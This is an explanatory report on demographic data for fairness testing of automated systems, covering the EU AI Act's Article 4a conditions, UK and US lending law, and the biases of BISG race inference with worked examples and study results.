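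*Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity* (Bogen, 2024), a guide from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US digital rights group, cites research by William Seltzer and Margo Anderson on the role of population data in human rights abuses. In 1942 the US Census Bureau gave the Army neighbourhood counts of Japanese Americans, without names, from the 1940 census. The Army used them in planning the forced removal of more than 100,000 people from the West Coast, most of them US citizens. A company file that linked ethnicity to home addresses would have been more useful to the Army than those counts, though a table of error rates by ethnicity would have been little use.

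Some US officials argue that collecting demographic data encourages discrimination. Olson and Savage (2026), in *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*, report that the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, said before the July vote that annual reports might push employers to discriminate in order to diversify. The Federal Reserve used a related argument when it kept the restrictions on consumer lenders in 2003. Bogen and colleagues note that critics of those restrictions pointed to mortgage lending, where lenders had to record race and the predicted harm had not followed.

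Finally, a company may measure a gap and do little about it. Andrus and Villeneuve warn that a company that holds the data and chooses the definition of fairness can make a few adjustments and advertise the system as fair. It may also blame a demographic group for a result that comes from how institutions treat that group. For instance, a model that predicts crime from arrest records may mostly predict whom the police arrest. They argue that the main harm of some systems comes from using them at all, and that collecting demographic labels to make them fairer would distract from that harm.

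### The cost of not measuring

The reply is that the harm continues whether or not anyone records it. Bogen and colleagues quote a 2003 analysis of racial disparities in healthcare, according to which having the data does not guarantee action, but lacking it "essentially guarantees" inaction. Andrus and Villeneuve give the example of the early COVID-19 pandemic, when many US states and local authorities left race out of their records despite a federal request. This largely hid the particular danger to Black, Indigenous and Latino people until collection and estimates improved.

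Complaints, interviews and small studies can expose a problem without a demographic database, and Andrus and Villeneuve recommend them. Many of Holstein and colleagues' interviewees learned of serious failures from customers or the press. But this works best for people who complain loudly and for failures that are easy to see. A voice assistant that misunderstands one group slightly more often than others, for example, may never attract public attention.

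Evidence that collecting demographic data reduces discrimination is limited. Health disparities in the US narrowed after 2003, when insurers began a joint effort to collect more data, and occupational segregation has declined since the 1964 Civil Rights Act. Bogen and colleagues do not claim that the data caused either change, only that improvement often depends on measurement.

Critics also suspect that companies use privacy as an excuse. Bogen warns practitioners against treating the difficulties as "an excuse for inaction", and says that too much deference to privacy can obstruct work against discrimination. The interviews give some support to this suspicion, since the departments that raised privacy concerns also feared finding a gap they would have to fix. Companies have been more willing to obtain demographic data when it had commercial uses. Facebook inferred users' "ethnic affinity",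 and LinkedIn was inferring gender for advertising before it used the inferences to balance recruiters' search results.

Any particular refusal may still be honest, since a privacy lawyer may have objected to the advertising too and lost that argument. But if the company guesses ethnicity to sell advertisements and refuses to do so for an evaluation, it isn't applying the same standard to both uses, so privacy can't be its whole reason.

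Several of the objections mainly concern permanent, general-purpose records. A one-off study that uses volunteers, has a fixed purpose and deletes its data early leaves much less to reuse than an ethnicity field in every customer's account. Better security does not help, however, if a company does not intend to fix the problems it finds. Andrus and colleagues therefore advise organisations to set a goal, and to give a team the power to act on the results, before they collect any data. Like Andrus and Villeneuve, they also want the people concerned to have a say in which data a company collects and what counts as fair. One proposal is a data trust, in which an independent trustee controls access to data that members have pooled.

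### What CDT recommended, and recent practice

Bogen's guide says companies should look for bias even when they lack demographic data, but that this lack doesn't justify collecting data carelessly. Where possible, companies should avoid creating or storing labels that they can easily connect to individuals. They could instead compare areas with different populations, search for clusters of users with unusually high error rates, or interview people who use the system. They should keep traits that others perceive separate from how people describe themselves, and work with the affected communities from the start.

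If a company does need individual labels, Bogen recommends combining several safeguards. Airbnb gave one anti-discrimination team sole access to its data on guests' perceived race and let users opt out. Meta invited some Instagram users to answer a survey about race and had the encrypted answers split among outside institutions so that nobody held a complete response. It also estimated race from names and postcodes, but did not describe giving users any choice about this. Experts convened by the Partnership on AI, the non-profit organisation behind Andrus and colleagues' study, strongly preferred letting people opt in. Bogen points out that an opt-in approach can spoil the measurement if some communities respond much less than others.

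The guide also asks regulators to specify which methods they accept and to reconsider bans on collecting demographic data. This would help with refusals that come from uncertainty, but less with those that come from cost or missed business targets, unless regulators also required companies to test.

Recent interviews suggest that a legal requirement to test for bias matters a great deal. In Black and colleagues' study of US lenders, one lawyer said that testing without a legal mandate could add to a firm's legal risk. Participants in Andrus and colleagues' study had expressed a similar fear several years earlier. A specialist who worked with insurers had seen no regular bias testing among them and thought they would start only if forced to. The 2025 interviews in the previous section, which found little fairness testing outside lending, are consistent with this.

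A few lenders have begun to relax their internal barriers. At some, the team that builds a model now finishes its best version and then tests it for unequal effects itself, instead of waiting for a separate department. Progress has been slow because firms still worry that regulators or courts will treat any use of race during development as discrimination.

Even when a lender successfully measures a gap between demographic groups, little may change. The fairness team usually advises, and business managers decide whether a fairer model is worth the trade-off. Several firms would accept almost no loss of accuracy to narrow the gap. One specialist said that model builders often objected to a change of 0.000001 in a standard accuracy score that runs from zero to one. Another asked why a firm that let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or even 5% over time before retraining it could not accept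 the same loss to reduce discrimination.

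## The EU law permitting sensitive data for bias testing

Since 27 July 2026, EU law has allowed companies and public bodies to process special category data to detect and correct harmful bias in the AI systems they supply or use. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added this permission as Article 4a of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The permission removes one of the legal doubts that had made company lawyers cautious, but it comes with six strict conditions, and the GDPR still applies in full.

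### Why the GDPR's own exceptions rarely help

EU directives prohibit discrimination on grounds of age, gender, disability, religion or belief, racial or ethnic origin, and sexual orientation. The GDPR's Article 9 ban covers data on the last four. An employer must not discriminate by ethnicity, but usually may not hold the data that would show whether it does. It can break the law unknowingly, because indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice, even unintentionally, puts one group at a particular disadvantage without an objective justification. For example, a hiring program that favours certain postcodes could disadvantage an ethnic group in this way.

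*Using sensitive data to prevent discrimination by artificial intelligence* (Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2023) examines whether any of the GDPR's exceptions would let an employer use ethnicity data to check an AI system for discrimination. Guessing ethnicity from names would not avoid the GDPR's ban on using such data, because Article 9 also covers data that reveal ethnic origin.

Explicit consent is the most obvious exception. But if an employer asks job applicants for permission to record their ethnicity, their consent is generally invalid because they may fear that refusing will cost them the job. The employer could instead ask rejected applicants after filling the post, but it might find the question awkward, and if many people refused, the sample would not be representative. To compare outcomes, the employer would also need data from the people it hired, who may feel unable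 to refuse because they depend on it for their pay.

The exception for employment and social security law applies only where a law or collective agreement authorises the processing. The exception for legal claims covers court cases that exist or are imminent, so a company can't use it to audit a system in case someone sues later. Two more exceptions, for substantial public interest and for research or statistics, need a basis in EU or national law. In 2023, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius knew of no law in any EU country that provided such a basis for auditing AI. Some discrimination scholars had called it a myth that data protection law hindered such audits, but the two researchers found no detailed argument for that view.

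### The argument over a new exception

Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought the strongest argument for a new exception was that organisations could then check their own systems for bias. Equality regulators could also inspect those systems more easily, and researchers could study them if organisations shared the data. Testing might also increase public trust, but the two scholars gave this little weight because refusing to collect sensitive data might do the same.

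Some arguments against an exception apply even if nobody misuses the data. The EU's Court of Justice and the European Court of Human Rights accept that merely storing personal data can interfere with fundamental rights. The data could also be leaked or reused. The Dutch population register recorded religion and ethnicity before the German occupation, and the Nazis used it to find Jewish residents.

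A company might also use fighting discrimination as a pretext for collecting sensitive data on a large scale. Agathe Balayn and Seda Gürses warned in a 2021 report for European Digital Rights, a network of civil society groups, that policies promoting "de-biasing" could increase data collection about the people most vulnerable to surveillance. They also objected that de-biasing techniques treat bias as a purely statistical problem and neglect the needs of the people affected.

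Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius found the balance difficult and doubted that an exception was justified yet, because methods for auditing and correcting AI systems were still immature. This objection applies more to correcting bias than to detecting it, since comparing error rates is simple once the labels exist. Better methods would not resolve the concern about surveillance, which depends on who holds the data and for how long.

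### From Article 10(5) to Article 4a

The AI Act places most duties on providers of high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many systems used in hiring, education, essential services and law enforcement. Providers develop an AI system, or have one developed, and offer it under their own name, while deployers use a system in their work. Article 10(2) requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and testing data for harmful bias and take measures against it. When the Act became law in 2024, it included an exception in Article 10(5) that would have let these providers use special category data to do so.

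Van Bekkum (2024), in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, welcomed Article 10(5) as an attempt to balance privacy and non-discrimination but found large gaps in it. Deployers could not use the exception, even though they know which people a system affects. The exception also covered only high-risk systems, which do not include dating apps. The dating app Breeze therefore could not have relied on it to obtain its users' ethnicity, even though the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had found in 2023 that Breeze could, and must, change its algorithm to prevent discrimination.

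Article 10(5) never took effect because the new regulation deleted it six days before it was due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, the Commission proposed the change on 19 November 2025, and political agreement followed on 7 May 2026.

The regulation explains its reasons in recital 9, part of the introductory text that helps courts interpret a law. The recital states that detecting and correcting bias is a substantial public interest because it protects people from harm such as discrimination. The GDPR allows an EU law to lift the Article 9 ban for such an interest, provided that the law is proportionate and contains suitable safeguards. Recital 9 adds that deployers' actions can also cause harmful bias, and that such bias can arise in systems outside the high-risk category. Its example is a tool that scores applications for public permits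 or licences, where bias could keep some groups from using public services.

Article 4a therefore covers many more organisations than Article 10(5):

| Organisation | Article 10(5) | Article 4a | Duty to look for bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system | Covered | Covered by paragraph 1 | Yes, under Article 10(2), starting in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Not covered | Covered by paragraph 2 | None created by paragraph 2 |
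| Provider or deployer of any other AI system or model | Not covered | Covered by paragraph 2 | None created by paragraph 2 |

Paragraph 2 applies only to biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Its last sentence states that it creates no obligation to detect or correct bias. Breeze could now use ethnicity data if it met the conditions. The developer of a similar app who did nothing to detect or correct bias would not break Article 4a, but would still be liable under discrimination law if the system discriminated.

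Paragraph 1 may be too narrow for some disaggregated evaluations. It permits bias detection in accordance with Article 10(2), which concerns the data used to develop a system. Van Bekkum concluded from the same words in Article 10(5) that a provider could not collect sensitive data to look for bias in the model itself or in a customer's use of it. On that reading, a provider could check whether an ethnic group was missing from its test data, but perhaps not whether the finished system made more errors about that group. A regulator could read the paragraph more broadly, since comparing errors on the test data is an ordinary way to look for bias. Paragraph 2 doesn't mention datasets, so providers of less risky systems may have more freedom to test than providers of high-risk ones.

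### What "strictly necessary" demands

Suppose a Greek company rents a Dutch employer a tool that ranks job applications. The company wants data on applicants' ethnic origin to check whether the tool wrongly rejects qualified applicants from some ethnic groups more often than others. Hiring tools like this are high-risk, so paragraph 1 covers the company as the provider and paragraph 2 covers the employer as the deployer.

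Each may process the data only as far as strictly necessary. Van Bekkum interprets these words through two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. In *Schecke* (2010), the court found a measure unnecessary because less intrusive ones could have achieved its aims effectively. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), it held that a law on retaining communications data should have had precise limits. The supplier would therefore have to specify which bias it was looking for and how ethnicity data would reveal it, and a general wish to make the tool fairer would probably not be enough. It would also have to use data on no more people, and keep it no longer, than it needed.

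The number of people the supplier needs data on depends on the size of the gap it wants to find. Suppose the tool wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants from the majority and 30% from a minority. To have an 80% chance of detecting this gap at the usual 5% significance level, the supplier needs about 290 qualified applicants from each group. If the rates were 20% and 22%, it would need about 6,500 from each. A supplier that hasn't decided how large a gap matters will find it hard to show that its sample is as small as possible.

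### The hiring tool and the six conditions

Under condition (a), the supplier must show that it could not detect and correct the bias effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. Synthetic data are artificial records that imitate the patterns in real ones. The supplier has a good argument that they would not remove the need for real data. Artificial applicants are useful only if they reproduce how ethnicity relates to schools, postcodes and careers among real applicants, and the supplier needs a real sample with ethnicity labels to learn those patterns. Van Bekkum suggests providers may need the exception just to create synthetic data.

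Anonymised data could be a bigger obstacle. If the supplier could obtain anonymous records that included both ethnicity and the details its tool uses, it would probably have to use them. Ethnicity totals by postcode from a statistics office would rarely be enough, because people who apply for a particular job may not be typical of their neighbourhood. The supplier could also fail this condition if it had not considered a test that doesn't require ethnicity data, such as submitting the same application under different names, and could not explain what that test would miss.

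Condition (b) requires pseudonymisation, up-to-date security and technical limits on reuse. The supplier could store the ethnicity answers under random codes in a separate database that its product software can't query. Condition (c) restricts access to authorised people with a duty of confidentiality and requires the supplier to document that access. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), which lists compliance questions for recruitment tools, recommends checking that logs record every access, so that the company can detect unauthorised viewing.

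These measures take engineering time but are otherwise manageable. The supplier is more likely to fail to comply later, when another team finds a use for the data. *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) considers a company that collects sensitive data to correct bias in recruitment and then also uses the data for other purposes. It concludes that the company would break both the AI Act and the GDPR.

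Condition (d) forbids passing the data to other parties or letting them have access. This is a serious difficulty for the supplier because the applicants deal with the employer. If the employer asked them about their ethnicity and sent the answers to the supplier, it would be transferring the data to another party. The supplier could ask the applicants directly, but many might not answer a company they had never heard of. It would be safer for the employer to run the test itself under paragraph 2, using the supplier's software, and send back only the number of applicants and errors in each group. Those totals would be anonymous if the groups were large enough.

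The same condition makes independent audits difficult. Article 4a covers providers and deployers, and an outside auditor is neither. On an ordinary reading, an auditor or university researcher who opened the labelled records would be another party with access to them. A contractor that processes data only on the provider's instructions has a stronger argument that it is not another party, because the GDPR does not count such a contractor as a "third party". But Article 4a uses the broader term "other parties" and does not define it.

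The cautious solution is for the auditor to design the test and the supplier's authorised staff to run it, with only the totals going to the auditor. The auditor must then trust the supplier to have used the right records, which makes the audit less independent. Researchers gain little from the exception in this form, although van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius had expected them to benefit if organisations shared their data.

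Condition (e) requires the supplier to delete the data once it has corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first. For example, a supplier that finds a gap in March, changes the tool in May and confirms in June that the gap has closed must then delete the labels. If it retrains the tool in December, or a new client attracts different applicants, it can't tell from the June results whether the gap has returned. It would have to collect new labels and justify the collection again.

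According to van Bekkum, the legislators left monitoring out of Article 10(5) to stop providers from processing sensitive data continuously throughout a system's life. Article 4a has the same wording on deletion. A supplier that kept labels in case they became useful would not meet the deletion condition. It could keep the group totals, and van Bekkum thinks it could also create anonymised or synthetic data before deleting the originals. However, job applications would be hard to anonymise because they are so detailed. If the test finds no bias, there is nothing to correct, so the data must be deleted by the end of the retention period.

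Condition (f) requires the supplier to record why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not have achieved the aim. A supplier that has done the work for condition (a) can meet this one with little extra effort. A supplier could fail condition (f) by writing only that it wanted to "test for bias", without naming the groups, the measure of error or the alternatives it rejected.

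### What the GDPR still requires

Even if the supplier meets all six conditions, it also needs one of the legal grounds in Article 6 of the GDPR, which apply to all personal data. Van Bekkum considered legal obligation the most plausible ground, because Article 10(2) requires providers to look for bias. But that duty does not apply yet, and Article 4a creates no duty, as its second paragraph states. The supplier will probably need another ground for now, and deployers like the Dutch employer will probably need one in general.

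A private company's most likely alternative to consent is legitimate interest, which can include protecting people from discrimination. The company must inform people about the processing and give them a chance to object. Objections could skew the sample, as refusals of consent can. A public body may instead be able to rely on the public interest.

Article 4a also doesn't give the supplier any labels, and applicants can still leave the ethnicity question blank. Article 4a is not limited to self-reported labels, so the supplier could estimate ethnicity from names, but the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. Van Bekkum knew of no agreed best practice on whether ethnicity labels should come from the people themselves or from fixed criteria.

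### When the duty to look for bias begins

The 2026 regulation made the permission available immediately but postponed the duties. For hiring tools and the other uses on the AI Act's high-risk list, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products already covered by certain EU product safety laws, they start on 2 August 2028. The regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and unprepared national authorities. It applies Article 4a early so that providers can test for bias while they prepare.

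Many existing systems will stay outside the duty for longer. If the Greek supplier puts its tool on the market before December 2027, the high-risk duties will apply only if it significantly changes the tool's design after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes. A private employer could therefore use an old hiring tool for years without the supplier ever having a duty under the AI Act to examine it for bias.

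### What the data protection authorities wanted

The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, supported the draft regulation's wider exception in principle in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026). They reasoned that no list of high-risk systems could include every system that might harm people, and that undetected bias could affect far more people than the testing itself. But they wanted clear limits to prevent abuse.

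The authorities' main success was in tightening the necessity test. The Commission's draft would have let providers of high-risk systems use the data where "necessary", and other organisations where "necessary and proportionate". The authorities asked for strict necessity in every case, and the legislators agreed. The authorities had also warned that the draft did not make clear whether other organisations would have a duty to look for bias. In response, the legislators added the sentence that rules out such a duty.

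On other points, the authorities got only part of what they wanted. They had asked for the exception to cover less risky systems only where the possible harm was serious enough to justify using sensitive data. Paragraph 2 lists the relevant kinds of harm but sets no separate threshold for severity, and "a negative impact on fundamental rights" could describe many biases. They had also asked for specific examples, but recital 9 gives only the one about permits and licences. How the exception works in practice will therefore depend largely on the national data protection authorities, which the opinion identifies as the main supervisors of processing under Article 4a.

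The EDPB and the Commission planned to issue joint guidelines on the GDPR and the AI Act later in 2026. The guidelines could settle whether a hired auditor counts as another party and how much evidence a company needs to show that synthetic data would not suffice. Technical standards should eventually help too. In 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to specify procedures for detecting and addressing bias in data.

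A separate Commission proposal, also from November 2025, would amend the GDPR itself. For now, an organisation that can't meet the conditions of Article 4a has to rely on the older exceptions.

### Equality monitoring in the UK

The UK created a broader exception in its Data Protection Act 2018, while it was still in the EU. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius knew of no other member state that had done so. The Act lets organisations process data on ethnic origin, religion or belief, health and sexual orientation to identify or review whether different groups receive equal opportunity or treatment, provided the purpose is to promote or maintain equality. The exception is not specific to AI and does not require deletion once the organisation has corrected a bias, so a UK supplier could justify testing its hiring tool every year. It also has no special ban on access by other parties, although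 the ordinary rules on sharing personal data apply. Organisations may not use the data to make decisions about a particular person or in a way likely to cause someone substantial damage or distress, and they must stop using a person's data if that person tells them to in writing. They also need a written policy on how they will comply and how long they will keep the data.

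## US lenders that infer race because they may not ask

British law lets a lender record its customers' ethnicity to check whether it treats them equally. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans lenders from discriminating by race, sex, religion and several other characteristics. Regulation B, which implements the act, also generally bars them from asking applicants about race, ethnicity or sex, so a credit card company has to avoid racial discrimination without knowing its customers' race.

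Mortgages are the main exception, because the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires most mortgage lenders to ask for each applicant's race, ethnicity and sex and report the answers to the government. If someone applies in person and declines to answer, the loan officer has to judge these by appearance or surname. The government publishes the records without names, and researchers use them to check methods for estimating race.

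Other lenders may ask applicants to state their race only if answering is voluntary, can't affect the decision and is used solely to check the lender's own compliance (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018, *Fairness Under Unawareness*). Regulation B protects the results of such a self-test from regulators and plaintiffs if the lender corrects any likely violation, but it doesn't protect an analysis of existing loan files. Lenders that test car loans or credit cards mostly estimate race from names and addresses instead.

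### The rules in late 2026

Until July 2026, a lender could violate Regulation B through disparate impact, meaning a policy that looks neutral but harms one group more than others without a good business reason. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation, ended this liability with *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), in force since 21 July. According to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), the bureau concluded that a ban on discrimination "on the basis of" race does not refer to an action's effects. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) notes that the bureau adopted the rule as proposed, although most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed it.

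The new rule left the ban on asking about race in place, so testing for unequal effects is as difficult as before, but lenders now have less reason under federal law to do it. Deliberate discrimination is still illegal, and the Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages.

The change may not last. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), it is unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau. On 29 October, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second lawsuit seeking to overturn the change. Rouzer (2026) reports this in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, written for one of the organisations representing the plaintiffs.

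States can also keep their own rules. New Jersey's disparate-impact rule took effect in late 2025, and the Mortgage Bankers Association sued in September 2026 to block it, arguing that it forces lenders towards race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). Unless the lawsuit succeeds, a lender with customers in New Jersey still has a legal reason to test for disparate impact.

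Lenders to small businesses will soon have to collect demographic data under Section 1071 of the Dodd-Frank Act, passed in 2010. The CFPB's first rule implementing that section, from 2023, never took effect because of lawsuits and repeated delays, as Steptoe's *CFPB Substantially Scales Back Section 1071 Small Business Lending Rule* (2026) explains. The 2026 version covers fewer lenders, which must start collecting data on 1 January 2028 and reporting it in 2029. The bureau also removed several data requirements, including loan prices, reasons for denial and detailed racial subcategories, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Narrower Version of Section 1071 Small Business Lending Rule*. Evaluators will be able to use the data to compare approval rates across groups, but not interest rates.

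### How BISG works

The usual way to estimate race is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG, which the research organisation RAND developed. It needs a surname, an address and two public census tables. One table gives the racial make-up of the people with each common surname. The other gives the number of people from each group in each small area. BISG combines them using Bayes' rule:

P(group | surname, area) = P(group | surname) × P(area | group) ÷ the sum of this product over all groups

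P(area | group) is the share of the group's national population that lives in the area, not the group's share of the area's population.

Suppose a borrower named Smith lives in an area with 600 Black residents, 350 white residents and 50 others. About 71% of Americans named Smith are white and about 23% are Black. The US has about 190 million white people, 40 million Black people and 100 million others.

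| Group | Share of Smiths | Area's share of the group, per million | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.71 | 1.84 | 1.31 | 27% |
| Black | 0.23 | 15.00 | 3.45 | 72% |
| Other | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 1% |

Dividing each product by their total, 4.79, gives the probabilities. Based on the area alone, Smith has a 60% chance of being Black. The surname raises this to 72% because Black people make up 23% of Smiths but only about 12% of the population. A real calculation would treat Hispanic, Asian and the remaining groups separately.

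BISG assumes that, within a racial group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live. This isn't quite true, since relatives with the same name often live near each other. *Promises and Limits of Inferring Protected-Class Data for Disparate Impact Testing* (Appel, Borden and colleagues) also describes two weaknesses in the census tables. The surname table leaves out names with fewer than 100 bearers, and it covers 97% of Black Americans but only 86% of Asian Americans. BISG has to rely on the address for people whose surnames are missing.

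The area table contains false zeros, partly because the Census Bureau adds random noise to protect privacy. If the table shows no Hispanic residents in a block, BISG gives everyone there a zero probability of being Hispanic, even someone with the surname Garcia. A newer version of the method corrects for this and uses a longer list of names.

An evaluator can assign each person to their most likely group, which would label Smith as Black. They can instead require a probability of at least 75%, which would leave Smith out as unknown. Or they can weight each person by the probabilities, counting Smith as 0.72 of a Black borrower and 0.27 of a white one. If the lender's model made an error about Smith, 0.72 of that error would then count towards the Black total.

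Lenders' compliance teams, outside consultants and regulators all run these tests. A lender may use estimated race to check its decisions but not to make them, so many of the lenders that Black and colleagues studied withheld the estimates from their model developers. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) reports that draft rules in Colorado and guidance in New York also contemplate using estimated race to test insurers.

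### Why weighting can hide most of a gap

Suppose a lender's customers live in two areas of equal size. Group B makes up 80% of one area and 20% of the other. In both areas, the lender's model is wrong about 15% of group B and 5% of everyone else, so the true gap in error rates is 10 percentage points.

An evaluator who knows only where each customer lives sees an error rate of 13% in the mostly-B area (0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 5) and 7% in the other. Weighting customers by their area's probabilities gives estimated error rates of 11.8% for group B (0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 7) and 8.2% for everyone else (0.2 × 13 + 0.8 × 7). The gap between these estimates is 3.6 points, just over a third of the true 10-point gap.

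The probabilities in this example are exactly right, and a larger sample would give the same estimate. The estimate is too small because weighting gives everyone in an area the same average error rate, which attributes some of group B's errors to their neighbours.

Chen and colleagues derived a general formula for the bias. Let A be 1 for members of group B and 0 for everyone else, and let Y be 1 if the model makes an error and 0 if it doesn't. Z is the information used to estimate group membership, such as surname and area, and p is the probability of belonging to group B given Z. Group B's true error rate is the average of A × Y over all customers, divided by P(B), the group's share of those customers. The evaluator can't observe A, so they use p instead.

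Among people with the same Z, the average of A × Y equals p times their error rate, plus the covariance of A and Y. The covariance is positive if members of group B have more errors than other people with the same Z. Weighting leaves it out, so with a large sample:

estimated rate for B − true rate for B = −E[Cov(A, Y | Z)] ÷ P(B)

Here E means the average over all customers. The estimate for everyone else is wrong in the opposite direction, so the bias in the gap between two groups is:

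estimated gap − true gap = −E[Cov(A, Y | Z)] ÷ (P(B) × (1 − P(B)))

In the example, the covariance in each area is 0.8 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.6 points. Dividing by 0.5 × 0.5 gives 6.4 points, which is the part of the gap that weighting missed.

The bias disappears if people with the same Z have equal error rates regardless of group, because the gap then comes entirely from differences between places or surnames. Weighting understates the gap if group B does worse than its neighbours and overstates it if group B does better. Weighting is therefore poor at detecting a model that treats people on the same street differently by race, which an evaluator would particularly want to find.

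Chen and colleagues point out that an evaluator can remove this bias from approval rates by including in Z every input an automated system uses to decide. This wouldn't generally work for error rates, because whether a rejection was an error also depends on whether the applicant would have repaid the loan, which the system's inputs don't fully determine.

### Why assigning the likeliest group can err either way

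In the two-area example, assigning everyone to their area's most likely group gives error rates of 13% and 7%. That 6-point gap is closer to the true one but still too small. The label for group B includes some people from outside the group, whose lower error rate reduces the group's average. It also misses members who live in the other area, but this doesn't change the average because their error rate is the same as the rest of the group's.

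When outcomes vary by area, inferring race from where people live can exaggerate the gap between groups. Chen and colleagues imagine a lender that approves everyone in a rich area and nobody in a poor one. The rich area has 70 people from an advantaged group and 30 from a disadvantaged group, and the poor area has the reverse. The true approval rates are therefore 70% for the advantaged group and 30% for the disadvantaged group. If the evaluator assigns everyone to their area's majority group, the 30 disadvantaged people who got loans count as advantaged, the 30 advantaged people who were refused count as disadvantaged, and the estimated rates become 100% and 0%.

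In another of Chen and colleagues' examples, the disadvantaged group has an approval rate 10 percentage points higher than its neighbours in each area but lives mostly in the poor area, where fewer people get loans. The table compares the three cases, and the weighted figures for Chen and colleagues' examples are calculated from their numbers.

| Example | True gap, in points | Weighted estimate | Likeliest group |
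|---|---|---|---|
| Group B has more errors than its neighbours | 10 | 3.6 | 6 |
| Approval depends only on area | 40 | 40 | 100 |
| Disadvantaged group does better than its neighbours | 10 | 18.4 | 46 |

The researchers then tested both methods on about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012. The public records omit surnames, so they estimated race from location alone and compared the results with the race recorded on each application. Labelling people above a threshold overstated the gaps in approval between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants. Weighting understated them, because most people lived in areas where white applicants had higher approval rates than their Black or Hispanic neighbours.

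Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased the share of applicants without a label from 6.5% to 63% and also increased the overstatement. Chen and colleagues warn against concluding that a low threshold is better. The 50% threshold did well on these data because two errors happened to offset each other, and an evaluator without the true labels can't tell whether that will happen in other data.

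### Tests against people's own answers

BISG is much more accurate for some groups than others. Xin and colleagues tested a version that also uses first names on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated their race. Assigning each voter to the most likely group was right 81% of the time. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| Group | Members labelled correctly | People with this label who belong to the group |
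|---|---|---|
| White | 91% | 86% |
| Hispanic | 79% | 74% |
| Black | 65% | 74% |
| Asian | 57% | 67% |
| Other | 13% | 20% |

The method labelled nearly a third of Black voters as white. Evaluators who quote only the overall figure would hide this.

Xin and colleagues also matched each voter to the average monthly price of car insurance for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same postcode. Black voters' prices were $2.66 higher than white voters' with self-reported race, and $3.42 higher with inferred race. Mislabelling voters would by itself have reduced the gap to $1.71, but the errors varied with each area's racial make-up and wealth, as prices did, and this more than reversed the reduction. Because prices varied only by place, age and sex, the study could not show what happens when an insurer charges neighbours differently by race.

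*Imputing Race* (Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez, 2026) compared seven methods of inferring race on 267,212 loans from the Paycheck Protection Program, a pandemic scheme for small businesses. The borrowers had stated their race, and the researchers measured how often each group had borrowed from online "fintech" lenders. BISG, its first-name version and a machine-learning method all reversed the gap in fintech borrowing between Hispanic and Asian borrowers. The first-name version labelled individuals most accurately overall, but it was the worst at estimating two of the six gaps between groups and overstated the Hispanic–white gap by more than 40%.

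A newer method called BIRDiE produced estimates close to the true gaps among white, Black and Hispanic borrowers. It assumes that a surname is unrelated to the outcome once race, location and other known details are taken into account. The method worked less well for Asian borrowers. Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez think this is because Asian surnames often indicate a family's country of origin, which is linked to very different economic outcomes. The loan data had business postcodes instead of home addresses, which may have made the location-based methods less accurate.

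An earlier study of Uber, *Imperfect Inferences* (Rieke, Hsu and colleagues, 2022), had more encouraging results. It used the self-reported race of riders who had agreed to share it for research, and compared groups on outcomes such as exposure to pollution and iPhone use. Appel and colleagues, one of whom worked on the study, report that the methods gave different sizes for the gaps, but that at least four of the five gave the same direction for every outcome. The study also had location data that most lenders lack, including where riders started and ended their trips, which worked better for measuring exposure to pollution.

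These results don't show that BISG generally gets the direction of a gap right even when it gets the size wrong. An evaluator can have more confidence in the direction if several methods that use different information agree on it. If they disagree, the pattern may suggest a cause. For example, a gap that appears only in estimates based on location may come from differences between neighbourhoods.

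A confidence interval reveals little about these problems. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Imputed Demographic Disparity Estimates* (2024) found that uncertainty about BISG's probabilities usually adds very little to the standard error and bias is probably the larger problem. A lender with a million customers could therefore report a very narrow interval around the wrong gap. Researchers can instead calculate upper and lower bounds on the gap, as they have for US tax audits.

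### The dispute over Ally's car loans

In 2013 the CFPB and the Justice Department accused Ally, a large car-loan company, of charging minority borrowers more than similar white borrowers. Ally bought loans from car dealers and let the dealers add to the interest rate. It had no record of borrowers' race, so the government estimated it with BISG. Ally agreed to pay $98 million, including $80 million for borrowers.

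Chen and colleagues note that the case was controversial partly because studies of mortgage data had found that BISG overstated disparities. In 2015 a staff report from the Republican-led House Financial Services Committee called the bureau's work "junk science" in its title. In 2018 Congress overturned the bureau's guidance on this kind of car lending.

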